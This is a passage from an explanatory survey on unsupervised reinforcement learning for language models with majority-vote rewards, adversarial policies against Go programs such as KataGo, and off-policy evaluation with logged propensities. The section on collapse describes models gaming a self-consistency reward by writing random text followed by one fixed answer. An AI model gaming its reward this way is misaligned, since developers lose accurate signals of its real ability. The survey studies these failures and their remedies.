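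*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss the most likely answer by chance. A larger sample helps only with the second cause. At an accuracy of 40%, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three answers and 98% of the time with 101. Without outside information, a clear majority looks equally trustworthy whether it is right or wrong.

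### Sharpening

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) extends this result to questions with any number of answers. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times a measure of how far the model has moved. The policy that maximizes this penalized reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, for example, an answer with a 60% share would rise to 80%. A real update goes only part of the way. But if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update raises its share, the share approaches 100%.

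This process is called sharpening because it concentrates the model's probability on the answer that was most likely at the start. To study it on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

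Sharpening can still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on half of its questions. On the other half, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer more often. After complete sharpening, it is always right on the first half and never on the second, so its average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. Somebody who asks each question once gets more right answers on average, but asking repeatedly no longer produces any right answers to the second half.

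Average accuracy can hide considerable damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, cites one in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Their accuracy on single attempts still stayed flat or rose.

### Gains from mostly wrong labels

The early gains can be large. Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions without showing them the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the competition problems of AIME 2024. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it got slightly worse on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, improved its average from 26.8% to 35.0%.

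If training only made the model more likely to give its initial majority answers, accuracy could not exceed the share of questions on which the initial majority was right. Yet in one run on the AMC competition, final accuracy on single attempts was more than 20 points above that limit. One reason is that the model votes again in every round, so better answers to some questions can improve the labels for others. Training on a question whose majority answer is wrong can also improve answers to other questions. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on each of six problems separately, choosing problems for which the most highly rewarded solution was usually wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training data changed from wrong to right.

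At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain that a wrong solution correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever its answer differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. Suppose that out of 100 solutions to a question, ten give the same wrong answer, three give the right answer, and 87 give other wrong answers, none more than twice. The label is wrong, but those 87 solutions correctly get 0, so 87% of the rewards are correct. When the label is right, all the rewards are correct. If that happens on 37% of the questions and the rest look like this example, the share of correct rewards is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 = 0.92.

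This protection is weaker than it sounds. In the example, all ten solutions with a reward of 1 are wrong and all three right ones get 0, so the update still favours a wrong answer. Zuo and colleagues point out that the share of correct rewards can be higher for a weaker model, because its wrong answers are more scattered. Once sharpening has made the wrong solutions all give the same answer, almost every reward on the question is wrong, as in the two-answer example.

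Some of the gains on Qwen models may also have little to do with the votes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. The model may have already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the gains on Llama are better evidence for the method.

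At test time, the main alternative is a majority vote over the model's answers, which requires no training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared a model's majority answers before and after it trained on the test questions, and found noticeable but fairly limited gains. Much of the large improvement on single attempts therefore comes from the model giving in one try an answer it could already find by voting.

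### The fall after the rise

Shafayat and colleagues also used the method for ordinary training, in which the model is tested on separate problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on three recent competitions. With the MATH and AIME collections, training on votes reached about the same peak accuracy as training on true answers. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy from training on votes at first rose as fast as accuracy from training on true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while accuracy from training on true answers continued to improve.

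As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped. The model now wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This behaviour is optimal under the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. (It happens within a single training run, unlike the model collapse that builds up over generations of models.)

The same pattern appeared when He and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same DAPO problems. Training with rewards based on votes matched or beat training with true answers at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. In one such run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

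He and colleagues tested whether a poor choice of settings was the cause by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of solutions per question. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. When they combined everything that had made training more stable, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

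He and colleagues measured the time until collapse as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps across seven models. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The researchers recommend this measure as a test that takes little compute and needs no answer key, but their definition requires an answer key to determine which rewards are correct.

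A small answer key is enough to stop training before the model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the true answers to choose the stopping point. Accuracy on all the other tests was close to its peak at that step. In their runs, two signals that need no answers also changed at the moment of collapse: the reward jumped, and the model suddenly moved much further from the original. Such a jump is a warning sign, but its absence is less informative because sharpening can make a model more confident in wrong answers long before the collapse.

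### Confidence as a reward

A model's rewards can also come from the probabilities it assigns to its own words instead of from a vote. Several of these rewards are based on entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is and is zero when one option has all the probability.

The idea comes from earlier work on classifiers. An image classifier trained on clear photographs, for instance, might adapt to foggy ones by making its predictions on them more confident. In 2023, Press and colleagues tested such methods on long streams of changing images. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. Regularly resetting the classifier to its original state worked at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

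He and colleagues compared four confidence rewards with the majority vote on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Reward | What it measures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement between final answers | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | How far the prediction for each token is from treating all tokens as equally likely | Accuracy declined slowly |
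| Probability | The product of the probabilities of all tokens written | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | How concentrated the prediction for each token is, on average | Text became repetitive |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log-probability of the tokens written | Text became repetitive |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so it favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens but only 0.00003 for 100. Averaging over the tokens instead removes this penalty on length, but a model can then raise the average by padding its answer with repeated phrases, which are easy to predict.

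Shrinking or repetitive answers are easy to notice without an answer key. The majority vote and self-certainty lasted longer and did not collapse within one pass through the data, but their slow decline is harder to detect because it has no such obvious symptom.

### Why many questions collapse together

Training on small sets of questions was much safer. He and colleagues trained the model on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the test with three random seeds for the three smallest sets and got the same result. Training on the 40 questions of the AMC 2023 competition was also stable, which helps explain why the method succeeds at test time.

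A stable model can still be wrong about its own training questions. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was correct and the reward was still climbing, but accuracy on other competition problems had improved. The researchers suggest that with so few problems, the model learns isolated wrong answers without changing its general behaviour much.

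Ding offers a mathematical explanation for the role of the number of questions. Take N questions, each with the possible answers A and B, and let the model's score for A on question i be

z_i = u_i + λv.

The parameter u_i affects only this question, and v affects all of them with strength λ. In a language model, v could be a general tendency towards short answers or towards a particular number. Let F(z) be the push p(1 − p)(2p − 1) from before, where p is now the probability of A. An update with step size η then changes z_i on average by

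(η/N)F(z_i) + ηλ²⟨F⟩,

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all questions. The part with F(z_i) sharpens each question separately, and it gets weaker as N grows because each question comes up less often. The part with ⟨F⟩ does not weaken, because every question contributes to the same v.

Suppose the model answers A 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. The pushes on the shared parameter v are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and v doesn't change. If a chance fluctuation raises the shares of A to 61% and 41%, the pushes become +0.052 and −0.044. Their average is now positive, so v moves further towards A and the imbalance grows. If the shares start at 90% and 10% instead, the same fluctuation gives pushes of +0.067 and −0.076, which move v back. Small fluctuations grow when the leading answer on each half has a share below 79%, and shrink when the share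 is above that.

The outcome depends on a race. If each question reaches 79% quickly, the shared drift dies out and the questions keep their different answers. With more questions this takes longer, and the drift has time to pull all of them to the same answer. The critical number of questions is about

ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F(a))),

where δ is the size of the initial fluctuation, a is the initial lead in terms of the score, and F* = 0.096 is the largest possible push. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, for instance, the critical number is about 660 if the leading answers start with a share of 60%, and about 17,700 if they start with 75%. If they start above 79%, small fluctuations die out however many questions there are.

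This account fits several earlier findings. He et al. saw a threshold between 128 and 512 problems, and models with less concentrated predictions collapsed sooner. Shafayat et al. found that training on the third of the DAPO problems with the clearest majorities was stable for three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with true answers.

Ding also tested the mechanism in a small neural network of the kind used for language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The formula ranked the network's runs by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed, partly because training changes how strongly the questions affect each other.

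A simple way to prevent the runaway is to have the model vote on each question's answer once, before this training starts, and keep those labels fixed. Always giving the same answer no longer earns a high reward, because the labels differ between questions. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable at a similar level of accuracy. But any labels that were wrong at the start stay wrong.

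### How much exploration prevents collapse?

Developers can also add a term that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong this term has to be for a single question. In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a second term of strength c pulls the model towards giving all n possible answers equally often. There are three ranges:

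- Below c = 1/n, the model almost always settles on the answer that was most likely at the start.
- Above c = n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving all answers equally often.
- In between, the result depends on the starting point.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries for c are 0.10 and 0.28. Above 0.28, the model no longer collapses, but it guesses at random. Between the boundaries, a smaller c is enough if it is applied early, before the leading answer's share has grown. If that answer has a share of 20% and the other nine are equally likely, c has to exceed 0.18 to stop it from taking over. At 40%, c has to exceed 0.27.

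These boundaries depend on the reward, and for a majority vote among 16 samples they are 0.36 and 0.77. The training method also matters. Many developers use GRPO, which compares the rewards within a group of samples and divides the differences by their spread. As the answers converge, the spread shrinks, so the division magnifies the reward for agreement. A bonus for rare answers has to be two to three times as large if the developer adds it after this division instead of before.

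However strong it is, such a term cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that if exploration treats all answers alike, it preserves their order. If a wrong answer starts with 50% and the right one with 30%, the right one never overtakes it. To change the order, the term would have to favour the right answer, but neither the votes nor the term contains information about which answer is right.

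Exploration can keep the right answer from disappearing. In a test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but it lowered accuracy on single attempts. The bonus is therefore mainly useful if somebody has another way to recognise the right answer among the 32.

### Adding outside information

A few true answers can provide this information, but it matters where they are used. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained on majority labels but left out every question the majority got wrong, and accuracy remained stable.

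Their method, CARE, tries to achieve the same with true answers for only 20% of the questions. A small classifier estimates from the model's solutions whether the majority is likely to be right. CARE keeps the most reliable majority labels. Among the other questions, it buys true answers where they are likely to change the rewards most, and it drops the rest from training. The table shows average accuracy in percent over six sets of mathematics problems:

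| Model | Before training | Votes only | 20% true answers, chosen at random | 20% true answers, CARE | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Using true answers as labels for a random fifth of the questions gave practically no benefit over majority votes alone, because the other four fifths still had majority-vote labels. Training only on the fifth with true answers worked better than training on both. CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between majority votes and a full answer key.

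Dropping doubtful labels seems to be an important part of this. Another test used the full answer key to find the 20% of questions where a true answer would change the rewards most, but kept the majority labels for the rest. This did worse than CARE on all three models, even though CARE had to guess which questions those were.

A program can sometimes replace the person who supplies the answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an external tool, such as code execution, to correct the count. The tool can help even when it is unreliable. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right, but giving those answers extra weight in the vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding the answers it did not approve made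 the results worse. An unreliable check can therefore correct a close vote, but it is too inaccurate to decide alone.

In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer had to pass a stricter check by Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. One of the three models tested averaged 35.40% accuracy over nine benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 35.56% when trained on true answers. However, Lean checks only the formal statement, and a computer's translation of the question into that form may change its meaning. Of the answers that passed, 84.5% were right.

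A model can check its own answers on some tasks because checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct. The share of correct rewards fell until about step 200, as the model found wrong expressions that it approved, but then recovered. Accuracy rose well above that of a model trained on an entropy reward. But the base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tested, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

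The Lean check came closest to a full answer key, but these studies used different models and tests, so their scores can't be ranked directly. The choice also depends on the task, because Lean requires a question that can be translated into formal mathematics, and code execution requires something to compute. Where neither is possible, people have to supply the answers. The results for CARE suggest that a developer with a small budget should spend it on questions where the vote is doubtful, and leave out the doubtful questions that the budget can't cover.

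## Does beating its earlier versions show that a self-play system is strong?

In a board game, the rules decide who has won, so a program can learn from its results without an answer key or a vote. In self-play, a system trains on games against itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Its training repeats three steps:

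1. The network plays games against itself, and before each move a tree search looks ahead through likely continuations.
2. Training shifts the network's proposals towards the moves that the search preferred, and its estimates towards the final results.
3. The updated network plays the next games.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how this loop started with no knowledge of good play and overtook chess and shogi programs that people had refined for decades. One advantage is that the opponent improves with the learner, so the examples progress from easy to hard.

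A program wins half its games against an exact copy of itself, however well it plays. Developers therefore have new versions play older ones, and usually report the results as Elo ratings.

### Ratings that climb in a circle

The Elo system gives each player a number. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A player who wins 75% of the time is therefore 400 × log₁₀ 3 points ahead, or about 191.

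Suppose a developer rates each new version only by a match against the previous one. Version B beats A 75% of the time, and C beats B 75% of the time. If A also beats C 75% of the time, training to beat C can lead back to A. The four successive versions (A, B, C and A again) then have Elo ratings of 0, 191, 382 and 573. With a 573-point lead, the last version should beat the first 96% of the time, but it wins only half the games because the two are the same strategy.

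If three strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and all play each other equally often, each wins half its games and their ratings come out equal. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair plays when one player's advantage over another can't be found by adding up their advantages against a third. According to its website, KataGo, a strong open-source Go program trained by self-play, uses a variety of networks in its rating games to avoid such rock-paper-scissors effects. The website also warns that the ratings might still be mildly inflated, because the networks play only other KataGo networks.

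Strategic cycles occur in practice. *JiangJun* (2023) found one among successive versions of an AlphaZero program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In the video game StarCraft II, agents trained by self-play tended to forget earlier skills. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) reports that developers responded by training agents against a league of all previous players.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposes that cycles are common among middling players and rare among the strongest, just as a spinning top is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip. On this view, cycles should pose little risk to a very strong program.

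### Average and worst opponents

Exploitability measures how much a policy loses against the best possible opponent. Let u(π, σ) be the average score of policy π against opponent σ, and v the highest average score that any policy can guarantee against every opponent. Then

exploitability of π = v − min_σ u(π, σ).

If the players take turns to go first and there are no draws, v is 0.5. Version A scores 0.25 against B, so if A, B and C are the only strategies, A's exploitability is 0.25. A player who picks one of the three at random before each game scores 0.5 against each of them and has an exploitability of zero.

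A win rate is an average over the opponents a program happens to meet. If a program always beats 99 of 100 opponents and always loses to the last, its win rate is 99%, but its exploitability is 0.5, the highest possible value.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly. But any opponent that regularly beats the program gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

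### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo. The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the attacker started from random play, it first faced early, weaker versions of KataGo, then the strongest version, with more and more search.

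The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then prevented this mistake and trained another attacker, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute.

The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. If the players alternate colours, this means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47. Even with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

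Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so these results form a cycle. On the spinning-top picture, we would expect few cycles at this level of play. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave no useful warning of its losses. In games that it lost, the estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

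### Positions that self-play rarely produces

A likely explanation is poor coverage in the training games. In self-play, the same network controls both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, the side that could attack the ring uses the same rating and rarely attacks. The games then rarely show the ring's capture, so the error persists, as the hospital robot's error about the corridor did.

*Search-contempt* (2025) describes a similar problem in chess. If the network wrongly rates a position as good for White, Black avoids it, and the position disappears from the training games. The paper proposes a search designed to reach such positions, so that the next round of training can correct the network's ratings of them.

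Even when a position appears, the result of the game can be misleading. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used games with a known solution to look for lost positions that the player to move went on to win because the opponent, the same network, made a mistake. The network then learns to rate these positions too highly. The paper concludes that high win rates and smooth training curves don't show that a program plays perfectly.

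### Attempts to defend Go programs

Missing positions don't seem to have been the whole problem, because adding them to the training games didn't solve it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used a little search. But after about 50% more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 search steps per move.

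Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks with more of this training, as well as two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each program:

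| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
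| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

The nine rounds show that a system's record against past opponents can reveal little about its strength. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, and each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on. Yet the separately trained attacker beat the final defender after less than 5% as much training. Humans find the various rings similar and about equally easy to handle, but what the network learned about one didn't carry over reliably to the next.

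The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps. *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. But finding those attacks takes far more compute. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

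Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The original attacker won 24% of its games against this network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. But all 720 games for each network began from one of 24 openings that already contained a ring, and nobody trained the attacker further against the new network. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play, so the result doesn't show how the new design would perform if trained through self-play.

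### Where Go programs stand in 2026

KataGo began switching its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Higher ratings alone don't show that the new networks can handle rings, since the vision transformer played at a professional level and still lost to rings.

KataGo has also lost to a human in more ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo*, the program had never lost in its many earlier unofficial matches against professionals, even when it gave them two stones.

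The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin won the deciding game with calm, territorial play. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap. Still, the match gives information about how far ahead of a human the program is, which games between KataGo networks can't provide.

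### Better predictions without better play

Self-play can also make it hard to tell whether a change to the training method helps. Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, studied this in GuanDan, a Chinese card game for two teams of two. A match has several rounds, and the winners of each round advance by one to three levels. How much a given advance matters depends on the state of the match.

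The researchers first confirmed this on 390 held-out matches. Letting the effect of an advance depend on the state of the match lowered the log loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.5446 to 0.5398. The improvement was small but statistically clear (95% interval 0.0020 to 0.0077). Two other measures of accuracy didn't reliably improve.

They then built a predictor of the match winner and froze it. In one version of training, each round's reward included the change in the predicted chance of winning the match. The baseline lacked this term but was otherwise the same, including the starting network and number of training matches.

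To compare the resulting players, the researchers ran matches in pairs, with the teams swapped for the second match. They scored each player by the share of pairs in which it won both matches minus the share in which it lost both. A score of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a win rate of 55%. The table shows how much the extra reward changed the score on average:

| Training runs | Average effect | 95% interval | Runs with a positive effect |
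|---|---|---|---|
| First five | +0.034 | −0.080 to 0.147 | 3 of 5 |
| Five replications | −0.056 | −0.083 to −0.030 | 0 of 5 |
| All ten, in a separate pooled analysis | −0.030 | −0.084 to 0.025 | 3 of 10 |

One player from the first five runs looked like a clear success. Over 1,000 new pairs, it scored 0.143 (interval 0.103 to 0.183) against its baseline counterpart, a win rate of about 57%. More matches would have made this figure more precise, but only further training runs could show whether the method would work again. Wins against the starting network didn't show whether the extra reward helped, because players trained with and without it both improved on that network.

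The predictor had learned from matches played by the starting network. Adding its output to the reward changed how the players played and therefore what they learned from next. This may explain the gap, but Zou and colleagues couldn't identify a specific cause. They ruled out several simple ones, such as too little training or a poor choice of which version to test. The study covers one game and one learning method that gives every action in a round the same reward, so a more selective use of the predictor might still help.

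### When self-play comes with a guarantee

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, some forms of self-play provably approach an unexploitable strategy. One is fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player responds to the mix of everything the other has played so far, instead of only to the latest version.

Low regret also gives a guarantee. Suppose two players have played many rounds, player 1's average score is g, and each player's regret per round is at most ε. Then:

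- No fixed strategy would have scored more than g + ε against the mix of strategies that player 2 used. Since the best strategy guarantees v against any mix, v is at most g + ε.
- No fixed strategy of player 2 would have held player 1's mix below g − ε, which is therefore at least v − 2ε.

So the exploitability of player 1's mix is at most 2ε, which means a number computed from self-play limits how badly any future opponent can beat the system. But the guarantee holds only if the regret accounts for every possible strategy, including those that neither player tried. It also applies only to the mix of all versions, not to the latest one alone. In the circle of A, B and C, each version has an exploitability of 0.25 on its own, while an equal mix has 0.

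Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this idea to games with hidden information by reducing regret at each decision separately. Wang and colleagues note that it has beaten professional poker players but is hard to scale to very large games. Related methods that approximate an unexploitable strategy have scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than that of Go. In a game of that size, the guarantee for the exact method doesn't show how close a particular trained network is to an unexploitable strategy, so researchers still have to look for opponents that can beat it.

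## Which measurements stay informative when the learner chooses its data?

Opponents trained by outsiders revealed weaknesses in Go programs that the programs' games against themselves hadn't. Other learners also need evidence that doesn't depend entirely on their own choices. The usual way to get it is to take some of those choices away, which nearly always has a drawback.

### Random choices with known probabilities

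The hospital robot could take the corridor at random on 1% of its trips and record the probability of each choice, called its propensity. The log would then allow off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do.

Let π_l be the policy that collected the log and π_t the target policy, the one to evaluate. If record i contains the situation x_i, the action a_i and the reward r_i, the inverse-propensity estimate of the target policy's average reward is

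(1/N) Σ_i [π_t(a_i | x_i) / π_l(a_i | x_i)] r_i.

Each record is weighted by the target policy's probability of choosing the recorded action, divided by the logging policy's probability of choosing it. If the target policy would choose an action ten times as often as the logging policy did, each record of that action counts ten times.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips, ten of them through the corridor at 40 seconds each, and we want to estimate its average time if it always took the corridor. Each detour trip gets a weight of 0, and each corridor trip gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The estimate is 10 × 100 × 40 / 1,000 = 40 seconds, which is correct.

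This estimate is right on average over many logs, but the estimate from a single log can be far off. If the robot happens to take the corridor 13 times instead of ten, the estimate is 52 seconds. If it takes the corridor ten times but slips on one trip and needs 180 seconds, the estimate is 54 seconds. For this question, the log's 1,000 records are only as informative as about ten.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N solves the first problem, because 13 trips of 40 seconds then give an estimate of 40 seconds. A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's forecast and uses the weights only to correct the forecast's errors. If the forecast for the corridor is 45 seconds, the 13 trips change it by 13 × 100 × (40 − 45) / 1,000 = −6.5 seconds, to 38.5. But *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) shows that the variance of the doubly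 robust estimate still grows in proportion to 1/propensity.

If the robot never takes the corridor, every record has a weight of 0. The weighting method then estimates the corridor's time as 0 seconds, which would make it look faster than any other route. The doubly robust method would return the model's forecast, with no data to correct it. *DOLCE* (2025) gives the general rule that the weighting method's bias depends on how often the target policy would choose actions that the log can't contain, while the doubly robust method's bias depends on the model's errors for those actions. Evaluating those actions requires further assumptions, for example that the corridor is about as fast as a similar one elsewhere.

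This problem is common in practice. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that standard methods can't evaluate newly added actions. In online advertising, a deterministic auction gives the losing adverts a propensity of zero. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) reports that companies often can't randomise these auctions, for business or performance reasons.

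Sequences of actions are even harder to evaluate because the weights multiply. If an agent makes ten choices by coin flip, a target policy that prescribes all ten matches only one run in 1,024 on average, and that run gets a weight of 1,024. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a version that weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, so the first reward has a weight of at most 2. The method also works only if the logs are complete and no unrecorded factor affects both the choices and the outcomes.

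The choice of propensities greatly affects how accurately a log can be used to evaluate a target policy. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a target policy that picked at random among the ten best. A log of 1,000 recommendations, spread over the ten items that noisy estimates ranked highest, gave as accurate an estimate as a log of 100,000 spread over all the items. But such a narrow log can't be used to evaluate a target policy that picks other items.

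Douglas and colleagues prove that choosing items uniformly at random gives the smallest worst-case error when nothing is known about the target policy or the users. If both are known, the best propensity for an item is proportional to the target policy's probability of choosing it times the square root of its success rate. For example, if the target policy picks two items equally often and users play them 4% and 1% of the time, the log should contain the first item twice as often as the second. The estimate is then more precise than one from running the target policy itself, and users play 3% of the recommendations instead of 2.5%.

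### Corrections for changing propensities

A learner that adapts changes its propensities as results come in. In the earlier example of a corridor where half of all trips go smoothly, the robot returned only after a smooth first trip, and its expected average was 0.375 instead of 0.5. Suppose it now has a 90% chance of returning after a smooth trip and a 10% chance after a bad one. Its expected average is 0.4, which is still too low.

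Weighting removes this bias by dividing the second trip's score by the probability of making the trip, and counting the score as 0 if the robot stays away. The score's expected value is then 0.5 however the first trip went, so the average of the two scores is correct in expectation. But a smooth trip after a bad one now counts as 10. A few such trips can dominate the estimate, so the usual formulas for confidence intervals, which assume normally distributed errors, may not work.

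*Valid Post-Contextual Bandit Inference* (2025) warns that inference is generally invalid if it ignores adaptive sampling. One remedy it describes is to divide each score by an estimate of its standard deviation, calculated only from earlier data. In the example, the second score has a standard deviation of 0.55 after a smooth first trip and 2.2 after a bad one, so it would count about a quarter as much after the bad trip. With enough data, the error of such a weighted estimate, divided by its standard error, is approximately normal.

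*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) extends this approach to logs in which some propensities shrink towards zero. Its method gives later records less weight as the learner more strongly favours the option that looks best. In the paper's tests, the confidence intervals usually contained the true value at the intended rate and were narrower than those of other methods.

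Another approach is to simulate the whole experiment many times, including the learner's rule, and measure how far the averages differ from the true values. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) reports confidence intervals up to 50% narrower than those of existing methods, with large improvements for options that the design didn't focus on. Many clinical trials now change course in response to early results, so they have the same problem. *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional 95% intervals in such trials tend to contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

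Another limitation of ordinary intervals, which *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) emphasises, is that they are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose two options are equally good and an analyst computes a 95% interval for their difference after each of ten equal batches of data. The chance that at least one interval wrongly excludes zero is about 19%.

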